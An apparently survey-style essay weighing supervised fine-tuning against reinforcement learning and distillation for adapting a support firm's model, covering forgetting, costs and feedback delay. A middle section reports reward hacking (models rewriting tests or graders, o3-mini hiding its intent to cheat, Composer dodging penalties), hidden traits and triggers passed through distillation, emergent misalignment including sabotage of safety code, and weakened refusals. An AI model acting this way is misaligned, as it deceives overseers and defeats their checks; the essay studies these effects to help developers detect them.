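The damage to other abilities in the larger-teacher experiment fits a common belief that SFT causes more forgetting than RL. Much of the evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, varying the settings for both SFT and GRPO. It then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new and old abilities. GRPO improved performance on the new task while leaving older abilities almost unchanged. SFT made similar gains only with large losses in older abilities, most of all in mathematics.

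RL's Razor found that forgetting could be predicted from a single quantity, the KL divergence KL(π₀‖π) between the model before training (π₀) and after it (π), averaged over prompts from the new task. One experiment trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any even digit as a correct answer to an even one. An SFT dataset specifies particular answers, which may be ones the network was unlikely to give. RL rewards any correct answer, so the network can settle on those it was already likely to give. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this toy problem and 71% in the language models.

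On this account, SFT doesn't necessarily forget more than RL. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network the correct labels closest to its existing behaviour, SFT forgot less than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Forgetting therefore depends on how far the training text is from the student's existing behaviour, and text from an unrelated teacher is likely to be further from it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports this. It reports that, after training on answers from Qwen3-32B, Google's Gemma-3-12B forgot across a much wider range of tasks than Qwen3-14B-Base did.

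Later work suggests that the KL divergence may not be the whole explanation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also found that RL preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's earlier abilities, but KL divergence didn't fully predict how much of those abilities was lost. SFT learned the new task faster and disrupted more of the model's internal circuits. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that RL forgets too when a model learns one task after another. Its bound on forgetting depends on how much the model's outputs change on prompts from the old task. A penalty measured on the new task controls that change only if the two tasks are similar.

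A more direct objection is that the SFT runs used the wrong settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) had already reported that a lower learning rate reduced SFT's forgetting but left it short of the target score even with more training. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran that study's worst case for SFT, training Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions. With a different learning rate and batch size, SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. In a tool-use experiment, a gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than the most accurate run, but 9.27 points higher on older tasks.

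The legal questions in their study were an exception. SFT on American bar exam questions gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points, SFT's gain shrank to 7.3, while the on-policy method SDFT still gained 18.5. So on some tasks it is hard to learn much with SFT without forgetting. Their new tasks also didn't include mathematics, where *RL's Razor*, which tried many settings too, had found the largest gap.

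Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran the test closest to the situation of a firm with a larger teacher. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into a 1-billion-parameter student, and varied the learning rate independently of whether the student trained on the teacher's text or its own. At the lower of two rates, the student's average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, but at a rate five times higher it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Whether the teacher or the student wrote the text made much less difference, and the best accuracy on the target tasks was 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's.

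This experiment used the teacher's text for soft-label distillation, not SFT, and the models came from one family. Even so, the result suggests that much of SFT's 14.8-point loss in the Apple and Duke experiment was avoidable. It also gives a firm a cheap method to try before paying for on-policy training.

To find a training setting that limits forgetting, the firm has to test general abilities as well as refund decisions. Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting did not show in the training loss or in how far the weights had moved. But testing on three general benchmarks led them to the same settings as testing on all nine, and a simple search needed only four training runs per task instead of 21.

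Most deployed models have already been through RL, and *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that SFT after RL can substantially reduce reasoning ability. It attributes the loss to SFT changing the weights much more than RL does, which can overwrite what RL did. This is another reason for developers to run SFT before RL, but a firm adapting someone else's finished model can't choose the order.

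### Can a student surpass its teachers?

A student can score higher overall than each of its teachers without beating any teacher at that teacher's speciality. For example, one teacher might get 90% of refunds and 60% of order lookups right, while another gets 60% of refunds and 90% of order lookups right. Each teacher averages 75%, so a student that gets 85% right on each task scores ten points higher overall than either teacher.

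*Beyond the Best Teacher* (2026) reports such a case. It used a modified form of GRPO to train four teachers with different strengths, then distilled them into one student with OPD. The student had a higher overall mathematics score than any of the teachers, and it beat the strongest teacher by 6.9% on an instruction-following test. But on programming problems, one teacher was still more likely than the student to find at least one correct solution in eight attempts.

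SFT can produce the same effect on a small scale. The 14-billion-parameter student in the Merge-of-Thought experiment rose from 74.6% to 78.1%, passing two of its four teachers, DeepSeek-R1 (74.9%) and Qwen3-32B (76.8%), though its teachers were closer to its own level from the start. Even weaker teachers can help if the student has another source for the information they lack. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a student learned in pretraining from both ordinary text and a teacher's probabilities, and some teachers that were smaller or less trained than the student still improved it.

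Filtering can also help a student surpass its teacher, because a student that learns only from the teacher's successes can become more reliable than the teacher on those cases. It is uncertain how far this carries over to new cases. Filtering raised SFT's recovery by about seven points in the same-base study, but Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and found no significant improvement. Wrong answers to hard mathematics problems may still contain useful reasoning, as Microsoft found with its rollouts, but a wrong refund decision is probably less instructive.

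Training on a teacher's text can also introduce solutions that the student would hardly ever find. In *Learning What to Imitate* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 11.1% on AIME 2024 after training on student-written answers and 8.7% after training on teacher-written ones. But over 64 attempts, the teacher-trained model solved 46.7% of the problems at least once, while the student-trained model solved 41.7%. That difference is only one or two problems, but if it is real, training on the teacher's text gives later RL correct answers to reinforce on more problems.

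Fine-tuning on better teacher data can improve a model's scores as much as RL does. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million answers from QwQ-32B, and it averaged 55.3% on twelve benchmarks. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9%, and two models that other developers had made from it with RL averaged 51.6% and 52.9%. The starting models and the amounts of data differed, so this isn't a controlled test of SFT against RL, but it shows that a firm with a poor result from one teacher should try another before concluding that it needs RL.

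Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a reward can take a student further than its teacher's grades alone. Their method, Distilled RL, starts from GRPO and uses the teacher to decide which tokens of a successful attempt deserve most of the credit. For each token it computes

ρₜ = q(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ)

and multiplies the token's advantage by ρₜ divided by the geometric mean of ρ over the whole answer. Take a correct answer of two tokens. The teacher gives one of them a probability of 0.8 and the student gives it 0.2, so ρ is 4. Both models give the other token 0.5, so ρ is 1. The geometric mean is 2, and the two tokens get weights of 2 and 0.5. (The full method also limits extreme values of ρ.)

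Failed attempts keep GRPO's ordinary penalty. If the weights also applied to these attempts, the tokens the teacher rated highest would receive the largest penalties, and the student would learn to avoid them. When Wang and colleagues tried this, Qwen3-4B's average score fell by 8.8 points.

The main teacher was Qwen3-8B after GRPO, which averaged 59.0% on ten mathematics benchmarks. The students' averages were:

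| Student | Before training | OPD | GRPO | Distilled RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 56.0% | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 31.7% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 40.0% |

The 4-billion-parameter student matched a teacher twice its size overall and beat it on five of the ten benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from the reward, since GRPO without a teacher was only 1.6 points behind. On the HMMT 2025 competition, GRPO alone scored 27.4% and the teacher scored 25.6%. OPD improved quickly but levelled off below the teacher, and adding its loss to GRPO's gave a lower average than GRPO alone.

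The smaller students closed at most about a third of the gap to the teacher. They were limited by what they could learn, so a better teacher would not necessarily have helped. The teacher mattered most for the student from a different family, which gained 3.1 points more from Distilled RL than from GRPO. Wang and colleagues didn't include SFT on the teacher's answers, which would have been the cheapest alternative. Distilled RL needs rollouts, a verifier and the teacher's token probabilities, so a firm that could run it could also run ordinary RL.

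## Unwanted behaviour learned from rewards and from teachers

Training can improve a model's refund decisions and also teach it habits the firm doesn't want. RL reinforces whatever scores well, so it produces such habits when the reward is flawed. SFT copies the teachers' habits, some of which may come from flaws in the rewards used to train the teachers. A developer can read an SFT dataset before using it, but some faults don't show in the text.

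### Flaws in the reward

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two flaws that the software company Cursor found while training its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. One involved the tool calls Composer makes to read files and run commands. Cursor initially discarded any attempt that contained an invalid call, so those attempts had no effect on training, while other failures made the actions behind them less likely. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

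The other flaw was in the part of the reward that depended on the model's code edits. The model couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed the fall in edits and changed the reward. A support firm could have the same problem if it penalized wrong refund decisions but not replies that keep asking the customer for more details.

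A student can still learn unwanted behaviour when a teacher's grades replace the reward, as in OPD. When a student repeats a phrase many times, both models start to assign a high probability to another repetition, so their predictions agree and the loss falls. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) found that sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one teacher gave its best grades to overlong, repetitive answers, and its student learned to write them. The JustRL teacher gave better grades to short, correct answers, and its student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points.

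### Exploits in the teachers' answers

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an exploit can spread from a teacher to a student. The model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test that checks it. It can edit both, so it can pass by solving the problem or by rewriting the test.

The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as a firm using rejection sampling would. About 1.2% of these were cheats. Students fine-tuned on this data hardly ever cheated at first. But after RL with GRPO, using the same test as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of problems. It hadn't learned to cheat when trained with RL alone. When Khalifa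 and colleagues removed the cheats before SFT, cheating stayed near zero during RL and the model solved about 78% of the problems.

The student Llama-3.1-8B, however, didn't learn to cheat even when trained on the contaminated data. The paper doesn't establish where o4-mini learned to cheat, but it cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a related model, o3-mini, learned during RL to rewrite the scripts that graded it.

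The same flawed test filtered the data for SFT and set the reward for RL, but it did more harm as a reward. SFT could teach only the cheats that the teacher had already found. RL kept producing new attempts and reinforcing the ones that passed, and two of eight models learned to cheat that way without any SFT. A firm that stops after SFT may avoid most of the damage, but it may not notice the fault until someone trains the model further.

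A developer can also pass on faults by reusing its own RL rollouts. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problems. The habit spread to prompts that didn't request the personality, and many examples of it ended up in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. That model mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, although OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI doesn't report how much of the increase came from SFT and how much from RL.

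### Subliminal learning

A firm could delete every mention of goblins from its dataset and still pass on a teacher's preference. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from text unrelated to it. In their basic experiment, they prompted a teacher to continue sequences of numbers after telling it, for example, that it loved owls. They removed any output that referred to the trait, fine-tuned a student on the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher that had not been given the trait in its prompt.

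The replication in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) used 10,000 filtered outputs for each trait. In the most striking example, the teacher was prompted to love Donald Trump, and a Qwen2.5-7B student trained on its numbers named Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. The Qwen student also became less likely to name dogs, elephants or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them.

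The filter could not remove the preference, because no particular number stood for it. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's sequences from the control's, and it did little better than chance. Ordinary language can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teachers passed on a preference for an animal through accurate paraphrases of other people's sentences. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the sentences were unrelated to it and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it.

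A simplified calculation helps explain why a shared base model matters. Suppose the teacher and student started from the same weights, and training changed the teacher's by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, on whatever prompts the student trains on. To first order, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jd. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

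δ = η JᵀJd

and the overlap between this change and the teacher's is

d · δ = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student's first training step therefore never moves its weights against the teacher's change, and usually moves them partly along it, even if the prompts are only requests for numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind. If the student and teacher have different base models, d doesn't correspond to any particular direction in the student's weights. The calculation covers only the first step, and a positive overlap doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer.

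*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that even a skill can transfer in this way. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer ordinary instructions, and removed any answers related to counting letters or spelling. After SFT on the remaining answers, a student with the same base improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in another setup. A student from the Nemotron family didn't improve at all. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer of animal preferences from OLMo to Qwen. But using a different base doesn't always prevent transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites work in which traits crossed between models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects.

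The effect may depend partly on the student's training method. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. But Hu and colleagues trained only the student's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it. One negative test therefore doesn't show that a model is immune.

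### Specialists with the same base

Subliminal learning is an obvious concern with specialists, because they share the student's base by design. In the most relevant experiment, Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat at chess by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then trained students with the same base on its number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students were trained on the teacher's token probabilities, which seem to carry more than text does. In another experiment, a hidden rule made the model answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Transferring that rule through text alone took 50 times as much data.

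These teachers acquired their traits from prompts, added vectors or SFT, not from RL in a specialist's domain. No one seems to have measured whether hidden faults become weaker or add up when several specialists teach one student. The other specialists' data might dilute a fault found in only one teacher, but would be less likely to dilute one that several share. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found that related ones tend to transfer to one another, so specialists with similar faults might reinforce those faults in the student.

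Dilution does little to reduce visible faults when each teacher covers a different task. Suppose the refund specialist wrongly approves 3% of requests and supplies a third of the support firm's data. Those mistakes make up only 1% of the dataset but 3% of the refund answers, because no other specialist answers refund questions.

RL can also pass on hidden traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's preference can pass to a student through the scores the judge gives during GRPO. The effect appeared only under limited conditions, and the researchers didn't detect it with judges built on another model. A reward from a program that checks refund decisions wouldn't have this problem.

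### Wider changes after narrow training

SFT on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a wish to harm people and take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, didn't show the effect.

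Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on examples of gaming the evaluation of harmless tasks. The models also became misaligned in other ways, though this effect was weak or absent in two Qwen3 models. The same can happen in RL. Khalifa and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which Claude models learned to exploit coding tasks, then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code.

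It is unclear how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o. They also trained versions of 12 open models on secure and insecure code and compared them on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did so in one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, while *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data.

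Where the effect did appear, Schreiber and Goldstein could usually avoid it by stopping training earlier. The affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. A support firm that fine-tunes a small model on mostly correct replies is probably at low risk, but it can save and test checkpoints with little effort.

### Weaker refusals

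Harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets. In 84 of 138 runs, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. For seven of the models, trained with LoRA on 1,600 examples at a time, the results were:

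| Training data | Runs with weaker refusals | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (coding instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 | a few points at most |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | a few points at most |

An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers and people wrote Dolly's, so distillation isn't specifically to blame. The kind of task seems to matter more, and a support firm's free-form replies are probably more like Alpaca's answers than like solutions to mathematics problems. Training on mathematics isn't reliably safe, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, while Cao and colleagues found almost none in the same model.

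The fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the two using each original model's internal activations. After fine-tuning, the same classifier still separated them almost perfectly at the end of the request. But just before the answer began, the activations for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones, and this shift was largest in the models that complied most. Training on a teacher's outputs can have a similar effect. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that distillation on harmless tasks weakens refusals across several model families.

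RL may preserve them better. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that the rate of harmful answers fell by about 3 points on average after RL with verifiable rewards, and rose by about 25 after SFT. They give a theoretical reason, which starts from the solution π* ∝ π₀·exp(R/β) of the regularised RL problem. Let s be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, and let w = exp(R/β). Then

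change in the rate of safe answers = Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where both averages are over the starting model's answers. If safe answers are no more or less likely to earn the reward than unsafe ones, the covariance is zero and the rate doesn't change. But this treats each prompt separately. In a real model, all prompts share the same weights, so training on refunds could still affect how the model answers a request for help with a robbery.

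The experiment is also less conclusive than its averages make it look, because its SFT results come from only two models, both trained on different data from the RL models. One RL model did start from the same model as the two SFT models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On the largest set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time, that RL model 15.7%, and the SFT models 27.5% and 50.3%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distillation from a reasoning teacher kept toxicity closer to the original level than either direct SFT or GRPO did, but roughly doubled the rate of stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts.

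### What a developer can inspect

Before SFT, the support firm can check every refund decision against its rules, search for unwanted phrases, and have employees read a sample of the answers. If 1.2% of the answers are cheats, a random sample of 100 has about a 70% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 300 has about a 97% chance. Employees still have to recognise the cheat when they read it, and the firm then needs a way to find the others in the dataset.

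RL produces its data as it runs, so the firm can examine the prompts and the reward in advance, but not the attempts that later versions of the model will write. It has to save those attempts and watch for changes, as Cursor did with its rate of edits. Khalifa and colleagues removed cheats before SFT in one pass through the data, while their penalty for cheating during RL required a check on every attempt. Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to catch cheating, since Baker and colleagues found that heavier optimisation led o3-mini to hide its intent to cheat.

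A developer that trains specialists with RL and then combines them with SFT can inspect the specialists' answers before the SFT stage, as Microsoft did when it filtered out rollouts that exploited its reward. But inspection wouldn't reveal a preference passed on through number sequences, or that training on a set of harmless instructions would weaken refusals.

Automated methods can find some hidden traits. SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, searches for a prompt that would make the original model likely to write the dataset. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences, the prompt it found named the teacher's favourite animal. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer of traits without harming task performance. It is uncertain how well such methods would work on habits that a specialist learned through RL. No prompt that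 Dubiński and colleagues tried reproduced the letter-counting skill their students had acquired, so a search for a prompt might miss a fault that is similarly hard to reproduce by prompting.

The firm therefore also has to test the trained model, but ordinary safety tests can miss problems. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests, but it still gave some when the prompt resembled the original coding data. The support firm's tests therefore need to include harmful requests that look like ordinary customer messages.

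Another safeguard is to test the teacher directly. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests this, along with tracking where data came from. A firm can test its own specialists thoroughly and look back through their RL rollouts, but with another company's closed model it can only test the answers the service returns.

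## The cost and slow feedback of reinforcement learning

Monitoring rewards and checking rollouts for cheating add to the work of an RL run. Supporters of replacing RL with supervised fine-tuning argue that RL is already too expensive, and its feedback too slow, for most deployments. For small models, the compute for one run often costs between a hundred and a few thousand dollars. Creating the tasks and the reward and paying the engineers can cost more than the compute. Feedback is slow mainly when the reward depends on what customers do days or weeks later.

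### What a firm pays for

To train its model with RL, the support firm needs processors to generate the rollouts and update the weights. It also needs a set of cases, a verifier to score each attempt, and an environment, such as a copy of the order database where the model can issue refunds without paying anyone. Engineers have to build and connect these parts, and some training runs will fail.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the cost of training two Cantonese reasoning models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, from Qwen3 models. The successful RL runs took 1,697 GPU-hours, and three failed attempts took another 775. All the earlier training, including SFT, took 327 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, RL cost about $7,400, including the failed attempts, and the earlier training cost about $1,000.

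Generating rollouts took most of the time in the main RL stage. A typical update of the larger model took 889 seconds, and generation took 770 of those, or 87%. For the smaller model, the share was 81%. The larger model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the 16,384-token limit and accounted for most of the waiting.

The failed attempts all used the larger model. The first scored higher on the main measure, validation reward, than any later attempt. But the entropy of the model's output had fallen by 82%, a sign that its answers were losing variety. The second attempt was more stable but also lost entropy, and the third ran out of memory after two updates.

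Calculating the reward took only about 11 seconds over 150 updates in the first stage, which used school arithmetic. Designing it took more thought. The developers wanted correct answers with reasoning in Cantonese, so they multiplied each answer's score by a score for its language. If they had added the two, the model could have made up for lost language points with more correct answers. They also had to reject reasoning sections that contained only a word such as "none". The support firm would face similar choices, since a polite tone shouldn't make up for a wrong refund decision.

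Part of this expense was for repairing damage from SFT, which had lowered the larger model's average benchmark score by 12.5 points. After preference training and RL, the score was within 1.2 points of its level before SFT, and the model now reasoned in Cantonese. A project with better SFT data might have needed less RL.

Other published runs were cheaper. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports $120 to $140 of rented computing time per run. It compared three rewards with three runs each, for a total of $1,080 to $1,260. In *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), training agents for web browsing and household tasks cost $84 with SFT and $184 with a form of RL. The difference was small for web browsing ($60 versus $76) and large for household tasks ($24 versus $108). These figures exclude discarded development runs.

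Repeated runs can account for most of the cost of reinforcement learning. Single runs in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) took about 240 to 288 GPU-hours on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and testing each change to the method took another run of similar length. *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) limited each run to 20 or 40 wall-clock hours, but all its experiments together used about 80,000 GPU-hours. A firm that adopts a known recipe needs far fewer runs than researchers comparing recipes, but should still expect more than one.

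### Tasks, environments and engineers

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at startups that sell RL environments. The interviewees said a task, including its grader, usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simulated website costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of simulated websites, according to SemiAnalysis.

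At $200 each, 1,000 tasks would cost $200,000, many times the Cantonese project's computing bill. But these are prices for developers training general-purpose models. The support firm already has thousands of past refund cases and owns the software its model will use. It would mainly pay for making a safe test copy of that software and turning its refund rules into a verifier that the model can't exploit. One founder told Barber and Denain that checking a grader for exploits takes "many many iterations".

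Large developers can justify expensive tasks because they spend so much computing time on each one. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the cost for a leading model that makes 64 attempts at a task, with 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens:

64 × 500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five runs would bring this to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues' company sells such tasks, and their token price is what a customer would pay for Grok 4 rather than the cost of producing the tokens. If each attempt used 2,000 tokens, which would be plenty for most refunds, the same formula would give $1.92 per case.

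These computing figures exclude salaries. If an engineer costs the firm $15,000 a month, one month of work on the environment and reward costs as much as 5,000 GPU-hours at $3 each, about twice what the Cantonese project used for RL. SFT also takes staff time to collect and filter the teachers' answers. A good verifier could help with that filtering as well as provide the reward for RL.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

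If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, learning whether an attempt passed provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

bits of information. At a success rate of 1%, this is 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits, because the attempt nearly always fails and the firm could have guessed as much. The average number of attempts up to the first success is 1/p:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Average attempts to first success | Groups of 16 with both passes and failures |
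|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 10 | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 2% |

GRPO can learn only from the groups counted in the last column, so at a success rate of 1% it learns nothing from 85% of its groups. At that rate, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, but the firm would need 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

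Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want tasks with a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Tasks can also become too easy. A success rate of 99% gives the same 0.08 bits of information as 1%. One suggestion was to drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that with token-level distillation, by contrast, the information grows with the length of the text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model gains about three bits per token of ordinary text for most of pretraining. If a teacher's reply were about as informative per token, 300 tokens would carry about 900 bits, roughly 11,000 times as much as a pass-or-fail result at a 1% success rate.

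### Why fewer bits can be enough

Most of those 900 bits would be about wording. Suppose half of the model's attempts at a refund case begin with an apology and, independently, half look up the order date. Attempts that look up the date are right 80% of the time, and the others 20%. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are then both 0.5, so attempts with a lookup have an average GRPO advantage of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = +0.6, and those without have −0.6. Attempts with an apology average zero, because they are right no more often than the rest. Over many attempts, RL makes the lookup more common without changing how often the model apologizes. SFT on a teacher's reply that contains both makes both more common, because nothing in the reply shows which one mattered.

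Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* and test it by limiting how many parameters they trained. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics, on which it initially scored 76%. With only 13 trainable parameters, RL raised the score to 91% and SFT to 83%. With 120, the scores were 95% and 84%. SFT needed 100 to 1,000 times as many trainable parameters to match RL.

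The SFT data consisted of ready-made solutions rather than the model's own text, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on model outputs might behave differently. The experiment shows that a reward is a concentrated signal that a very small change to the model can capture. It doesn't show that RL takes less compute, because the model still has to generate all the rollouts.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) similarly distinguishes the amount of information from its relevance. If only the number of bits mattered, it argues, repeated SFT on a model's own successes would easily beat RL, and in practice it doesn't. But according to the essay, RL does have few bits to work with. RL can quickly adjust a strong model to a task, but the model has to learn things that take a great many bits, such as a language, from text.

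This gives the firm another reason to use SFT before RL. If training on teachers' answers raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, each later RL attempt provides about 0.88 bits of information instead of 0.08, and the first success takes about three attempts on average instead of 100.

### Three kinds of delay

People who call RL's feedback slow may mean the time it takes to finish a rollout, to see the real outcome, or to retrain and redeploy the model.

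Rollouts are slow when the task is long. In *Dockerless* (2026), a coding agent's attempts took 2,308 seconds on average (about 38 minutes), and scoring each one added 41 to 180 seconds, depending on the verifier. A refund decision takes far less time, and the firm can run many attempts at once.

A program can check a refund decision against the rules immediately, but the firm may care more about whether the customer complains again or stops buying, which can take much longer to find out. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), the weakest feedback a deployment produces is a customer's confirmation that a problem is resolved, a single bit that arrives after the agent has finished its work.

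Retraining the model, testing it for new faults and redeploying it depend mostly on the firm's own systems.

Suppose the firm handles 1,000 refund conversations a day and gives a reply a reward of 1 if the customer doesn't write again about that refund within two weeks. It deploys a model and collects conversations for one day, so the last outcome arrives 15 days after the start. Retraining and testing take one more day, so the firm can deploy the next model on day 16 and make about 23 updates a year. The main RL stage for the 8-billion-parameter Cantonese model took 400 updates, which would take more than 17 years at this rate.

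The firm could update the model every day by training on conversations from about two weeks earlier, but the replies in them would come from a version about 15 updates older. A standard correction weights each reward by the reply's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older one. But if every token in a 200-token reply has become 1% more likely, the whole reply has become 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, times as likely. A few replies with such large weights could dominate an update.

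With SFT, the firm can avoid the wait by selecting replies that worked in last year's conversations, whose outcomes are already known, and training on them. In RL, the model writes new replies that no customer has responded to, so the firm would need a verifier or a second model that predicts how customers will react. The two-week delay is therefore a good reason not to train with RL directly on customers' later behaviour, but it doesn't prevent RL with a program that checks refund decisions.

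### Training on live use

RL on real users can be fast when they react quickly. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version of its Composer model, turns their reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, tests the result and deploys it. Each cycle takes about five hours. Most interactions are short, so feedback arrives within an hour of a suggested edit.

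Jackson and colleagues chose to train on live use because real users are harder to simulate than the computer that runs Composer's commands. The short cycle also means the model in training has written all or nearly all of the text it learns from. In tests comparing versions on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Even so, Jackson and colleagues call the signal noisy and say that training needs large batches to make progress. They expect feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on tasks that last for hours, though each judgement should be clearer because users will be judging finished work.

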